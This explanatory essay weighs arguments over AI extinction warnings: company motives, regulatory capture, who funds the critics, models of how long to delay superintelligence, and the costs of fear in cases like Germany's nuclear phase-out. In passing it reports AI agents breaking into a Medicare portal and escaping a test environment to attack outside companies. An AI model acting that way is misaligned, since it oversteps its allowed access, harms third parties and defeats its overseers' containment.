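Alexander describes three suspicions about the companies' motives for their warnings. The warnings may be advertising, because a product thought capable of killing everyone will also seem capable of office work. They may be meant to distract people from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. Or the companies may want regulatory capture, with rules that only a few big companies can satisfy.

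He has three replies, which he considers decisive. The first is that experts without ties to the companies are just as worried. He cites the AI Impacts survey, in which most respondents were academics. Bengio is an academic too, and Hinton left Google before he began warning the public full time.

Others risked or gave up money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, a refusal that could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon, a researcher whose resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 set off that month's alarm, probably gave up millions.

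This is good evidence against the idea that the companies made up the danger. It is weaker evidence that outsiders are "just as" concerned, because Alexander gives no survey of company staff for comparison. Those who quit in protest are also, by definition, the most worried. The shares they lost show that they were sincere, but people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that outsiders who repeat the extinction story aren't really independent, because the industry has imposed it on everyone else by setting the terms of debate. The dates don't fit this well. Bostrom was writing about the dangers of superintelligence in 2002, and the Singularity Institute was warning about it in 2010, years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The companies seem to have picked up the story from outsiders. Ball is more persuasive when he complains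 that journalists treat anyone who builds AI as an authority on its future. Knowing how to train a model is quite different from knowing how governments and economies will respond to it.

Alexander's second reply is that the company heads were worried about AI risk before they had companies. Amodei discussed the subject at length with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry. In a 2017 podcast, while working at OpenAI, he said he hoped that competing AI organizations could cooperate on safety. That year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley told the *New Yorker* that Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

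Amodei's 2026 proposals resemble ones he was promoting when OpenAI had no chatbot to sell and Anthropic didn't exist, which is close to conclusive evidence that he is sincere. It is weak evidence about anyone else's motives. Hong notes that Altman started talking about slowing down after arguing that regulation would hinder AI companies. Brockman, who by Hedley's account once cared mostly about winning, now proposes limits on superintelligence. They may have changed their minds because the models changed, but their earlier opinions can't rule out a commercial reason.

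The last reply is that such plots would be incredibly dumb, which seems right about advertising. A warning might impress some investors, but it also frightens customers and encourages politicians to ban the product. LeCun, who has no sympathy for the companies, considers the warnings bad marketing. Still, companies sometimes do dumb things, so a plot is less likely but not ruled out.

Distraction would also be an odd goal for companies whose warnings drew attention to their own agents' break-ins. Korman (2026) wrote *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* after an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal. He thinks the companies have distracted themselves, which could happen without anyone intending it, and that their fixation on a coming "machine god" makes ordinary security worse. Companies could check this by comparing how quickly they and other software firms fix ordinary security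 flaws. Researchers have also tested whether extinction stories reduce concern about present harms, but their experiment measures the effects of the warnings, not the intentions behind them.

### The case for suspecting regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is the most plausible of the three charges, because rules can favor a company even if its leaders sincerely want them. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, sees it as a big risk of AI safety laws. Some people who want such laws worry about it too. In a comment on *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that supporters of regulation hadn't thought much about how capture could make extinction more likely.

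Whether a rule shuts out rivals depends mostly on how its cost varies with a company's size. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarizes an estimate by Alexander that safety rules add at most 1 to 2% to the cost of training a model. That wouldn't stop a serious competitor. But if audits cost $20 million regardless of the model's size, they would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run and 40% to the cost of a $50 million one. A law that covered every developer would then favor the largest companies. Covering only the most capable models avoids this problem.

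The critics disagree about what the companies want. Sacks suspected them of wanting rules that keep others out, while Hong quotes Huang as saying that "they're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have." A single weak national law that replaced stricter ones could do both. Amodei's November principles suggest a different aim, since they would keep both liability and most stricter state laws. But he published them two months after Huang spoke, and the wording of actual bills is much better evidence than an essay.

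### Does sincerity entitle a company to set the pace?

Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to his plan. Karpf's second article on the subject, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), argues that Amodei's concern comes second to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf thinks all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, because they would require other companies to adopt testing that it already does. He would prefer existing agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, to enforce the law more aggressively.

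Karpf gives an example of how good intentions could go wrong. He has seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an outside evaluator who works inside the company, has the same skills as its staff and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. If Anthropic's funders instead pay the evaluators just as well, the evaluators depend on the people they are supposed to check. He compares this to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001.

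Not every proposal benefits Anthropic. By Karpf's own account, the company was winning the race, and a compulsory wait before using new models hurts the leader most. But his main point still holds. A doctor who sincerely believes in a treatment doesn't get to approve it, and the same goes for an executive who believes in a particular pace of AI development.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, goes further in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) and treats sincerity as part of the problem. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the advice that people who think their AI company is being reckless should leave and tell the world, as Coxon did. Alexander opposes this advice. His alternative, as Buterin describes it, is for the more responsible companies to build dangerous AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it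 at the last possible moment before less careful rivals catch up.

Buterin thinks Alexander's plan is functionally the same as that of people who openly want to dominate the world with AI. In both, the good side has to hurry because the bad side is coming. A company that sincerely believes it is the good side may race harder than one that only wants money. Alexander's plan is better than an ordinary race if the leader stops to use its lead, but outsiders currently cannot make it do that.

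### What the critics stand to gain

The critics also have interests, some of them larger. Huang runs the world's most valuable company, which sells the chips for training and running AI systems, and a slowdown would probably reduce its sales. LeCun's AMI Labs, which Alexander describes as a $3 billion company, is betting on an alternative to language models, so he gains if investors believe language models have reached their limits. Pinker has no obvious financial stake, but he has defended his view in public since at least 2018, so he has a position to protect, as Alexander does with his forecast. By the reasoning in the table, Huang's denial should count for about as little as an equally self-interested warning.

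Money also connects organizations on the other side. Constantin reports LeCun's observation that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the safety funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). This link is a good reason to look for evidence from researchers who aren't paid by either organization.

The most detailed account of who is behind the criticism is Tyler Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), published in the newsletter Model Republic. Johnston used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 Twitter posts from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or saying that existing liability laws are enough. Each line of attack spiked right after Coxon resigned.

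He traced much of the activity to accounts with ties to the White House, to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and to political groups that oppose AI regulation, including the industry-affiliated Leading the Future. Andreessen Horowitz pays for some of this political work.

Johnston founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on AI companies' conduct, and he wants regulation, so he isn't a neutral observer. Because he looked for accounts that were promoting the attacks, he can't say what share of all criticism comes from the industry. A spike after a resignation that drew 173 million views could reflect coordination or simply many people reacting to the same news. He acknowledges that some of the busiest accounts had no known ties to the industry, and that groups warning about AI are well funded too.

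His evidence shows that people with money at stake are helping to spread the criticism, but not that they invented it, just as Anthropic didn't invent the fear of superintelligence. Goertzel was making several of the critics' arguments in 2010, when there was hardly any AI industry to fund them.

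## Could delay caused by fear cost more than AI itself?

Delay could do more harm than AI itself, because people die waiting for useful technology. Whether it does depends on how many people die because of the delay and how much safer it makes AI. Under fairly generous assumptions about what AI can do for medicine, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of human extinction by about 0.4 percentage points. Long delays have to lower that risk by much more to be worthwhile, and extra safety spending that causes no delay has to lower it by far less.

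### What a year of waiting costs

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.73%. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean that 30 million people die who would otherwise have lived. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion, so the delay would save as many lives as it loses, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of extinction by 30 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.37 percentage points. In general, the required reduction is 0.73 percentage points times the share of deaths that AI would prevent times the number of years of delay.

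| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Reduction in risk needed for a one-year delay | For a five-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.07 points | 0.37 points |
| 50% | 0.37 points | 1.8 points |
| 90% | 0.66 points | 3.3 points |

Even if the cures arrive gradually, a one-year delay moves the whole schedule back by a year and eventually causes about as many extra deaths as it would if the cures all arrived at once.

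If AI could prevent half of deaths, Amodei's proposed waiting period, which would delay powerful AI by roughly two to five months, would need to lower the risk by only 0.06 to 0.15 percentage points to be worthwhile. A ten-year slowdown of the kind Lifland's group might accept would need to lower it by 3.7 points. If AI would also remove the other existential risks that build up during a delay, the required reduction rises by about 0.08 points per year, based on Ord's estimates.

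The starting risk matters because a delay can't remove more risk than exists. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% can't justify even a one-year delay on these figures. If the chance is 5%, a one-year delay has to remove about 7% of that risk to be justified, and if it is 20%, about 2%. Critics who think the risk is tiny are therefore consistent when they oppose any delay. A one-year delay would be justified if McAleese is right in his guess that a year of alignment research lowers the risk by a full percentage point.

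Counting deaths gives the death of an 85-year-old the same weight as the death of a baby. If AI works like ordinary medicine and gives each person it saves another 15 years, while extinction takes an average of 40 years from everyone, the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a one-year delay drops from 0.37 percentage points to 0.14. If AI also stops aging, the old and the young have the same long future to lose, so counting deaths is about right.

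The table below changes the simplest case in two other ways. It adds 100 billion future people who will live only if humanity survives, and it allows for the chance that a delay doesn't work.

| Change to the simplest case | Reduction in risk needed when a one-year delay works |
|---|---|
| Future people count a tenth as much as living ones | 0.16 points |
| Future people count fully | 0.03 points |
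| 50% chance that the delay buys no safety | 0.73 points |
| 80% chance that the delay buys no safety | 1.8 points |
| 25% chance that the delay raises the risk by one point | 0.82 points |

A badly designed delay can therefore fail the test even if the danger is serious. On McAleese's guess, a year's delay with a one-in-four chance of working would lower the risk by 0.25 percentage points on average, which is too little to pass unless we give some weight to future people.

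### Counting everyone who could ever live

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated how much is lost through delay if possible future people matter as much as living ones. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10 trillion stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean the loss of more than 10 trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 potential lives a second.

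Bostrom argued that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though this argument seems to overwhelmingly favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a small fraction of their resources, while extinction wastes all of them. If the resources last a billion years, waiting 10 million years loses 1% of them, the same expected loss as a one-percentage-point risk of extinction. He concluded that lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

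The figure of 10 million years shows how much delay one percentage point of safety would be worth. It isn't a plan to wait that long, since some other disaster would almost certainly end civilization first. The figure also assumes that people can settle other stars. Most people would refuse to let 60 million people die every year for millions of years in return for one percentage point of safety. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley make a similar criticism of a prominent argument for longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. They say that democratic governments can't use an argument that demands extreme sacrifices from the present generation.

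Bostrom also wrote in the 2003 paper that people who care mainly about those already alive should put more emphasis on speed, because they have to balance the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the benefits arrive.

### Counting only people alive today

Twenty-three years later, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) did the calculation for that group. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. He supposes that if the attempt to build it succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death will fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

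If the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40. Here x is the chance that it kills everyone, 1,400 is the number of years people would have left if it succeeds, and 40 is the number they would have left without it. The condition holds for any x below 97%. If success would add only 20 years of life instead of 1,360, x must be below 33%.

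The 97% figure is easy to misuse. It applies only to a choice between now and never, and almost nobody who wants a slowdown wants superintelligence never to arrive. For a choice about timing, Bostrom uses these quantities:

- p is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens now.
- r is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance.
- m₀ is the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5%.
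- m₁ is the yearly chance of dying afterwards, about 0.07%.

His solution amounts to waiting for as long as:

r × p > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly drop in the risk of catastrophe exceeds the yearly loss from delay, which is roughly the chance of dying that year multiplied by the chance that a launch would have succeeded. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting initially removes about 2.1 percentage points of risk a year, against a loss of about 1.9. The gain shrinks as the risk falls, and after eight months it is smaller than the loss.

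| How much safety work cuts the risk each year | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| By 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| By 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| By 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The optimal delay is longest when the risk is high and safety progress is moderate. If progress is very fast, the safety work is soon finished, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little.

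The results depend on what people value. In the case with a 20% risk and 10% progress, discounting the future by 3% a year lengthens the best wait from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best choice is to launch immediately. Adding a realistic reluctance to gamble with one's life raises the best wait to about a year.

A bigger problem is the yearly death rate of 2.5%. Bostrom derives it from an average of 40 remaining years of life, treating a child as just as likely to die this year as a grandparent. In a world of 8.2 billion people, that rate would mean about 205 million deaths a year, but the paper's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million. The simplification matters less for waits of several decades, because today's population will age, but it makes a short wait look more than three times as deadly as it is.

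If his formula uses the real death rate of 0.73%, the best wait for a 20% risk and 10% progress is nearly 12 years instead of eight months. If the rate rises to 0.9% as today's population ages, the best wait is a little under ten years. With a 5% risk and the same progress, launching immediately is still best. So his method supports launching quickly when the risk is small, but much less often than his table suggests.

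### Fast first, then slow

In a more detailed version, Bostrom separates the time it takes to build AGI from any pause before developers deploy it widely. He expects safety research to advance quickly once researchers can study the actual system, then slow down as the easier problems run out. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should move quickly toward AGI and be prepared to pause briefly before full deployment.

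The recommended pauses mostly reflect his assumptions. He assumes that once AGI exists, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, at 25% a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts 3.6 months or 1.3 years, ending exactly when one of those two periods ends. Different guesses about the periods would produce different pauses.

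The advice also assumes that developers can contain a finished system while they study it. OpenAI's agents have already broken out of a test environment and attacked outside companies, so a more capable system might cause harm before anyone decides to deploy it. In that case, fast progress toward AGI would bring the danger forward, and the pause would come too late.

Bostrom says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy, and he lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. For example, if a pause exempts national security, AI work may move from civilian companies to the military, with less openness and perhaps less competent alignment research. A short pause might also become a permanent ban by default, if every new group of decision-makers finds a reason to wait longer.

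### Who may take the gamble?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström calls the paper's policy implications reckless. He has three main objections. The calculation leaves out future generations, whom he and many others care about. It measures people's well-being and mostly ignores their other preferences. And it doesn't address consent, although he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. He believes most people would reject even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in return for a chance to live to 1,000.

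He has no survey to support that last claim, and the evidence on what people value is mixed. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader cited a study by Schubert and colleagues, who found that people asked in the plainest way didn't consider human extinction uniquely bad. Another replied that governments plan for nuclear waste and climate change many decades ahead, so they clearly care about people who aren't born yet. The second reader also argued that earlier generations, using the same reasoning, would have risked everything for a very slim chance of immortality.

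Bostrom answered that he doesn't think ethics should count only existing people. He considers that one view among several that deserve some weight, so he thinks its implications are worth working out. This is a reasonable defense of the research, but it means nobody should quote the 97% as his opinion of how much risk is acceptable.

The objection about consent is the strongest, but it also applies to delay, since a 90-year-old with cancer hasn't agreed to wait ten years for a cure. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. A majority vote could settle who decides, but the young and the dying would still have different interests.

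### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks a similar question about income. How long should people keep using a hypothetical AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but also brings a 1% chance of extinction each year?

People should keep using the AI for as long as the growth is worth more to them than the lives it puts at risk. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times their yearly consumption. A 1% yearly risk of death is therefore as bad for them as losing 6% of their consumption, which is less than the 10% they gain. But as people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption, and they should stop when it reaches ten times as much. If the yearly risk is 2%, it is as bad as losing 12% of consumption from the start, and they should never switch the AI on.

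When to stop using the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists describe with a number called gamma. If gamma is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. People should then use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If gamma is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and well-being has an upper limit. People should then stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%.

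Jones also asks how large a one-time risk would be worth taking if AI permanently raised growth from 2% to 10% a year, and how the answer would change if AI also cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5%.

| Gamma | Largest acceptable risk with faster growth only | With faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Even infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because well-being has a ceiling. Longer lives make a much bigger difference. In Jones's model, after discounting later years, people's expected future is worth about 50 years with a 1% death rate and about 67 years with a 0.5% rate. A 25% risk would reduce the 67 years to an average of 50, so people could accept that risk and be no worse off. Faster growth raises the acceptable risk by a few more points. The argument for taking large risks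 therefore depends mostly on cures and hardly at all on wealth.

In this model, giving the future more weight can make people either more or less cautious. With infinite consumption and no medical progress, less discounting lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, but with a halved death rate, less discounting raises it from 30% to 91%. This result depends on the gains lasting for every later generation, and it still treats the choice as now or never.

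Jones calls his yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up", and he uses the models to show which assumptions matter, not to decide whether to stop. He treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, which would lower all the limits. He also leaves out safety research, and acknowledges that it may be best to wait while the risk can still be reduced. Someone who accepts the 29% limit can therefore still favor a delay, just as a patient who would accept a 29% risk of dying in surgery would prefer to wait a month for a surgeon who could reduce it to 20%.

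Houlden (2024), in a forum post also titled *The AI Dilemma*, extended the model to include pauses for safety work. A correction in August 2025 reported a coding error that had hidden some cases where pausing is best. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had already studied timing and was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept risks of a few percent. Binder also found that people who care only about their own survival should accept bigger risks than humanity as a whole should, so the people who control AI may launch it too early even if they calculate correctly.

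### The case for speed

Few advocates of speed rely on calculations like these. The best-known statement of their case is *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of nearly 7,000 words that Marc Andreessen published on 6 June 2023, a week after the extinction statement. Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that pays for some of the political work against AI regulation. Shin (2023) reports that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington. Summaries by NAB Amplify, a trade publication, and by his own firm in Andreessen and Casado (2023), *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, set out an argument along these lines:

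1. AI can improve almost everything people care about, by tutoring children, assisting professionals, and speeding up progress in medicine and on climate change.
2. It raises productivity, which creates jobs and growth instead of destroying them.
3. It won't destroy the world.
4. So developing it is a moral obligation, and free markets should decide its future.

He is right that the calculation should include AI's benefits, which people who discuss only its dangers leave out. But the conclusion depends on the third premise, which even very large benefits would not establish. Jones argues that great benefits and great dangers tend to go together, because an AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to pose an existential risk. A system that can cure most diseases, for example, could probably also help someone create one.

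Even if developing AI is an obligation, it doesn't follow that developers should go as fast as they can. Most of the benefits in the first premise could come from models that already exist, or from narrow systems that only do medical research. If a delay covers only the most capable new models, hospitals and schools can still use the others. People would miss out on the extra good that the next models would have done, which could be large but is smaller than the value of AI as a whole. New medicines also have to pass clinical trials. If the trials are holding cures back, delaying AI by a year delays the cures by less than a year.

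Andreessen's case is strongest against rules that delay useful products without reducing the danger. Suppose a medical AI tool would save 100,000 lives a year, and a frightened legislature holds it up for a year. The delay would lead to 100,000 deaths without making any dangerous system safer. Bostrom calls this failure "safety theater", in which paperwork crowds out the work that would lower the risk. Critics also argue that fear did great harm by holding back nuclear power and genetically modified crops.

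Goertzel makes the same point when he jokes about delay killing his grandma, but the joke supports caution equally well, since a catastrophe would kill her too.

### Harms of fear other than delay

People can delay a technology without being afraid, as they do when they test a new drug, and fear can speed AI up. A government that fears China's AI may race to build its own, and Bostrom warns that a campaign for a pause could encourage this by showing governments how much power the technology offers.

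Some of the harm is distress. Suppose warnings make 100 million people so anxious that each loses the equivalent of 5% of a year of life, or 5 million years in total. Extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of 8.2 billion people, so the warnings would make up for the distress if they lowered the risk of extinction by just 0.0015 percentage points. If the warnings achieved nothing, there would be no benefit to offset the distress.

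Concentrated power could do more damage than either distress or a short delay. To enforce a long pause, governments might have to monitor computing centers everywhere and decide who may build advanced AI. Bostrom worries that these controls could push the world toward totalitarianism. Suppose they carry a 1% chance of permanent tyranny, and people consider that half as bad as extinction. The expected harm would then equal that of a 0.5 percentage point increase in extinction risk, which is worse than a one-year delay in the simplest case. A milder worry is that only a few large companies would get permission to build the best models.

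But a race may concentrate power too, because the winner could end up with technology nobody else can match. A rule should be judged by comparing the power it would create with the power companies and governments would gain without it. Requiring companies to publish test results gives officials little power to abuse, while a secret licensing board could do a lot of harm. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to slow down and use up its own lead, partly because this needs no new authority and ends automatically when a rival catches up. However, he thinks current leads last only a few months.

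Fear can also damage safety research. If people demand a pause, don't get one, and no disaster follows, Bostrom expects the public to take the next warning less seriously. Some campaigners might turn to violence, and companies might respond to the pressure by playing down the danger and sidelining their own safety researchers. These risks are a good reason to make warnings specific enough for people to check.

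### Spending more without waiting

Most of the objections above are to delay, so they don't apply to a larger safety budget if capability research continues at the same speed. Cures would not be delayed, and nobody would have to police the world's computers. The remaining objection is that the money could have saved lives in other ways.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, compares AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's economic output to deal with a risk of death of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. The comparison doesn't show that the Covid response was wise. His other argument is firmer. American officials value a life at around $10 million when they decide what safety measures are worth, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000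 per person, more than a year's output per person.

If the danger lies somewhere in the next 20 years, it could be worth spending about 5% of output every year to remove the whole risk. If the spending removes only a fifth of the risk, about 1% a year is still worthwhile. Jones finds that at least 1% a year is justified in most of the scenarios he modeled, even if future generations are given no weight. Klement reports in an investment newsletter, *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, that the figure rises to 29.5% in one scenario that does give them weight.

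One percent of American output is roughly $300 billion a year, about 7,500 times what Open Philanthropy expected to spend on its 2025 call for technical safety research. At $10 million per life, the lives of all 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so spending 1% of output for a year breaks even if it lowers the chance of their all dying by about 0.009 percentage points, or 1 in 11,000. To break even, the one-year delay in the simplest case has to reduce the risk by about 40 times as much.

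The safety field has too few trained researchers to use $300 billion well next year. That is a reason to increase the budget in stages rather than keep it where it is. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that governments would spend much more on preventing catastrophes in general if they applied the cost-benefit analysis they already use for other policies, even without giving special weight to the far future.

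Extra safety work can cause a little delay if it takes people away from capability research. In the earlier example, moving 1,000 of 20,000 capability researchers into safety delayed the dangerous threshold by about a fifth of a year. If the benefits of AI are delayed equally, the move has to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.08 percentage points to justify the delay. It also more than doubles the safety work done before the threshold. Someone who worries about delay could therefore reject a five-year halt and still support the move.

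## Did fear do more harm than the technology in earlier cases?

Critics of the AI warnings often say that fear of nuclear power and genetically modified crops killed more people than the technologies would have. They are probably right about nuclear power in Germany and Japan, although estimates of the deaths vary widely. Fear explains only part of the delay to golden rice, the best-known case among crops. In other cases, people acted early on a warning and were probably right to do so. All these cases differ from AI in important ways.

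### Germany closes its reactors

In March 2011, a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The German government responded by shutting eight of its 17 reactors at once and scheduling the rest to close by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023. Nothing had gone wrong at the German plants, so critics have a clear example of fear ending the use of a technology.

*The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha) estimates what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) explains the method. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each power plant's hourly output from electricity demand, fuel prices, renewable supply and the limits of the grid. They then compared its predictions with and without the closures.

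Winters, in *The Unintended Consequences*, gives a breakdown, with electricity in terawatt-hours a year:

| | With the closures | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 86.2 | 139.4 |
| Hard coal | 118.3 | 89.8 |
| Lignite (brown coal) | 160.4 | 154.3 |
| Gas | 39.8 | 31.6 |
| Net imports | −17.2 | −27.4 |
| Renewables and others | 175.8 | 175.8 |
| Deaths a year from power-plant pollution | about 8,550 | about 7,400 |

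Hard coal replaced more than half of the lost nuclear power and caused about four fifths of the roughly 1,100 extra deaths a year. In the published version of their study, Jarvis and colleagues put the total cost at €3 to €8 billion a year, mostly from the extra deaths. They conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile.

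A rough calculation supports them. If a major accident costs €200 billion, the closures would have to prevent one every 25 to 67 years to break even. By 2011 the world's reactors had operated for roughly 15,000 years in total and had two accidents of the highest severity, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, eight reactors would have one about every 900 years. Even an accident ten times as expensive wouldn't quite justify the closures, although Deschenes notes that closing reactors also reduces the costs and risks of storing nuclear waste, which are hard to measure.

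The most serious criticism is that the table shows the same amount of renewable power in both columns. If the closures made Germany build wind and solar power faster, keeping the reactors would have meant less renewable power and more coal than the table shows, so the closures caused fewer deaths than estimated. *German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* makes this argument and adds that German investment helped make clean technology cheaper worldwide. Deschenes replies that the result holds after accounting for the faster investment.

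*Nuclear phase-out* (Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi, 2025) compared Germany with an average of other European countries with nuclear power, weighted to match Germany before the closures. Germany's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were higher than the comparison group's for years, but the gap began to narrow in 2017 and had disappeared by 2023. An earlier study that used the same method on total emissions, with data up to 2019, found a lasting increase. Carbon dioxide is only a rough guide to the pollution that kills people, but the newer result suggests that the harm faded after the early deaths.

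Other estimates of the death toll vary widely. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a 2025 preprint, estimates 5,800 avoidable deaths. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, a report by the campaign group WePlanet, estimates 19,200, assuming that coal replaced 98% of the lost power. If both totals cover about 12 years, they come to roughly 480 and 1,600 deaths a year, and the estimate by Jarvis and colleagues falls between them.

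In Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*, Berkeley researcher Mark Delucchi said everyone already knew coal was probably more harmful than nuclear power. He thought the important question was how much nuclear power the world should have in the long run. Jarvis answered that the German debate had focused on prices and carbon emissions and neglected air pollution. That is a good defense of the study, but Delucchi's point matters for the comparison with AI. Germany could have closed its coal plants first and its reactors later, and far fewer people would have died. Part of its mistake was the order in which it acted, and differential technological development is meant to prevent that kind of mistake.

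The closures were still popular, with 81% support in a 2015 survey. Deschenes suggests this is because people can easily picture a nuclear accident, while a death from air pollution is hard to trace to a particular power plant. This strengthens the case of those who criticize the AI warnings, since the patients who die because a cure came a year late also can't be identified.

### Japan saves electricity

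Japan got about 30% of its electricity from nuclear power before the Fukushima accident, and by May 2012 all its reactors were offline. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, argue that the shutdown killed more people than the accident did. Power companies burned more fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices, so people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimate that this caused at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. The accident caused 1,232 deaths, mostly linked to the evacuation. If the rest of the country responded to higher prices the same way, the national total from the shutdown would be about 4,600.

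Prices may not be the main cause, though. After the accident, the government also asked people to save electricity, with targets of up to 15% in the regions hit hardest by the shortage. It recommended setting air conditioners to 28°C or using fans instead. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) compared regions with different targets and estimated that the campaigns caused nearly 7,710 premature deaths a year, largely because people used less air conditioning in extreme heat. Prices rose by only 5 to 6% a year, which explains 10 to 30% of the fall in electricity use.

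Neidell and colleagues found extra deaths from higher prices in winter but not in summer, so both explanations could be partly right. But *Dynamic linear modeling of monthly electricity demand in Japan* notes that the government asked for electricity savings in winter too. Some of the winter deaths attributed to prices may therefore be due to the campaigns, especially if the regions that had depended most on nuclear power had both the highest savings targets and the largest price rises.

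Both teams trace the deaths back to the shutdown, so their dispute doesn't make it look any better. It does suggest that many of the deaths could have been avoided even with the reactors off, for example by telling old people to keep their air conditioning on. Fear was also only part of the reason for the shutdown. A disaster had just exposed a real weakness, and the reactors had to meet new safety standards before they could restart. A complete comparison would include any accidents that the inspections prevented, which nobody can count.

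### Who delayed golden rice?

Golden rice is genetically modified to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Scientists had a prototype in 1999, but in 2014 farmers still weren't growing it commercially anywhere.

In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) estimated that India lost about 1.4 million life years over roughly a decade because Golden Rice was delayed. In their model, a government may sensibly postpone an irreversible decision if it expects to learn more. They calculated that the feared costs of Golden Rice would have to be at least $199 million a year to justify India's delay, and they treat this figure as an indicator of the opposition's power.

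People easily mistake life years for lives. If the whole loss came from the deaths of children who would each have lived another 60 years, it would equal about 23,000 deaths. The number would be lower if part of the loss came from years spent blind or ill. Yet Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* cites the estimate after claiming that only the approval process kept the rice from saving "millions of lives".

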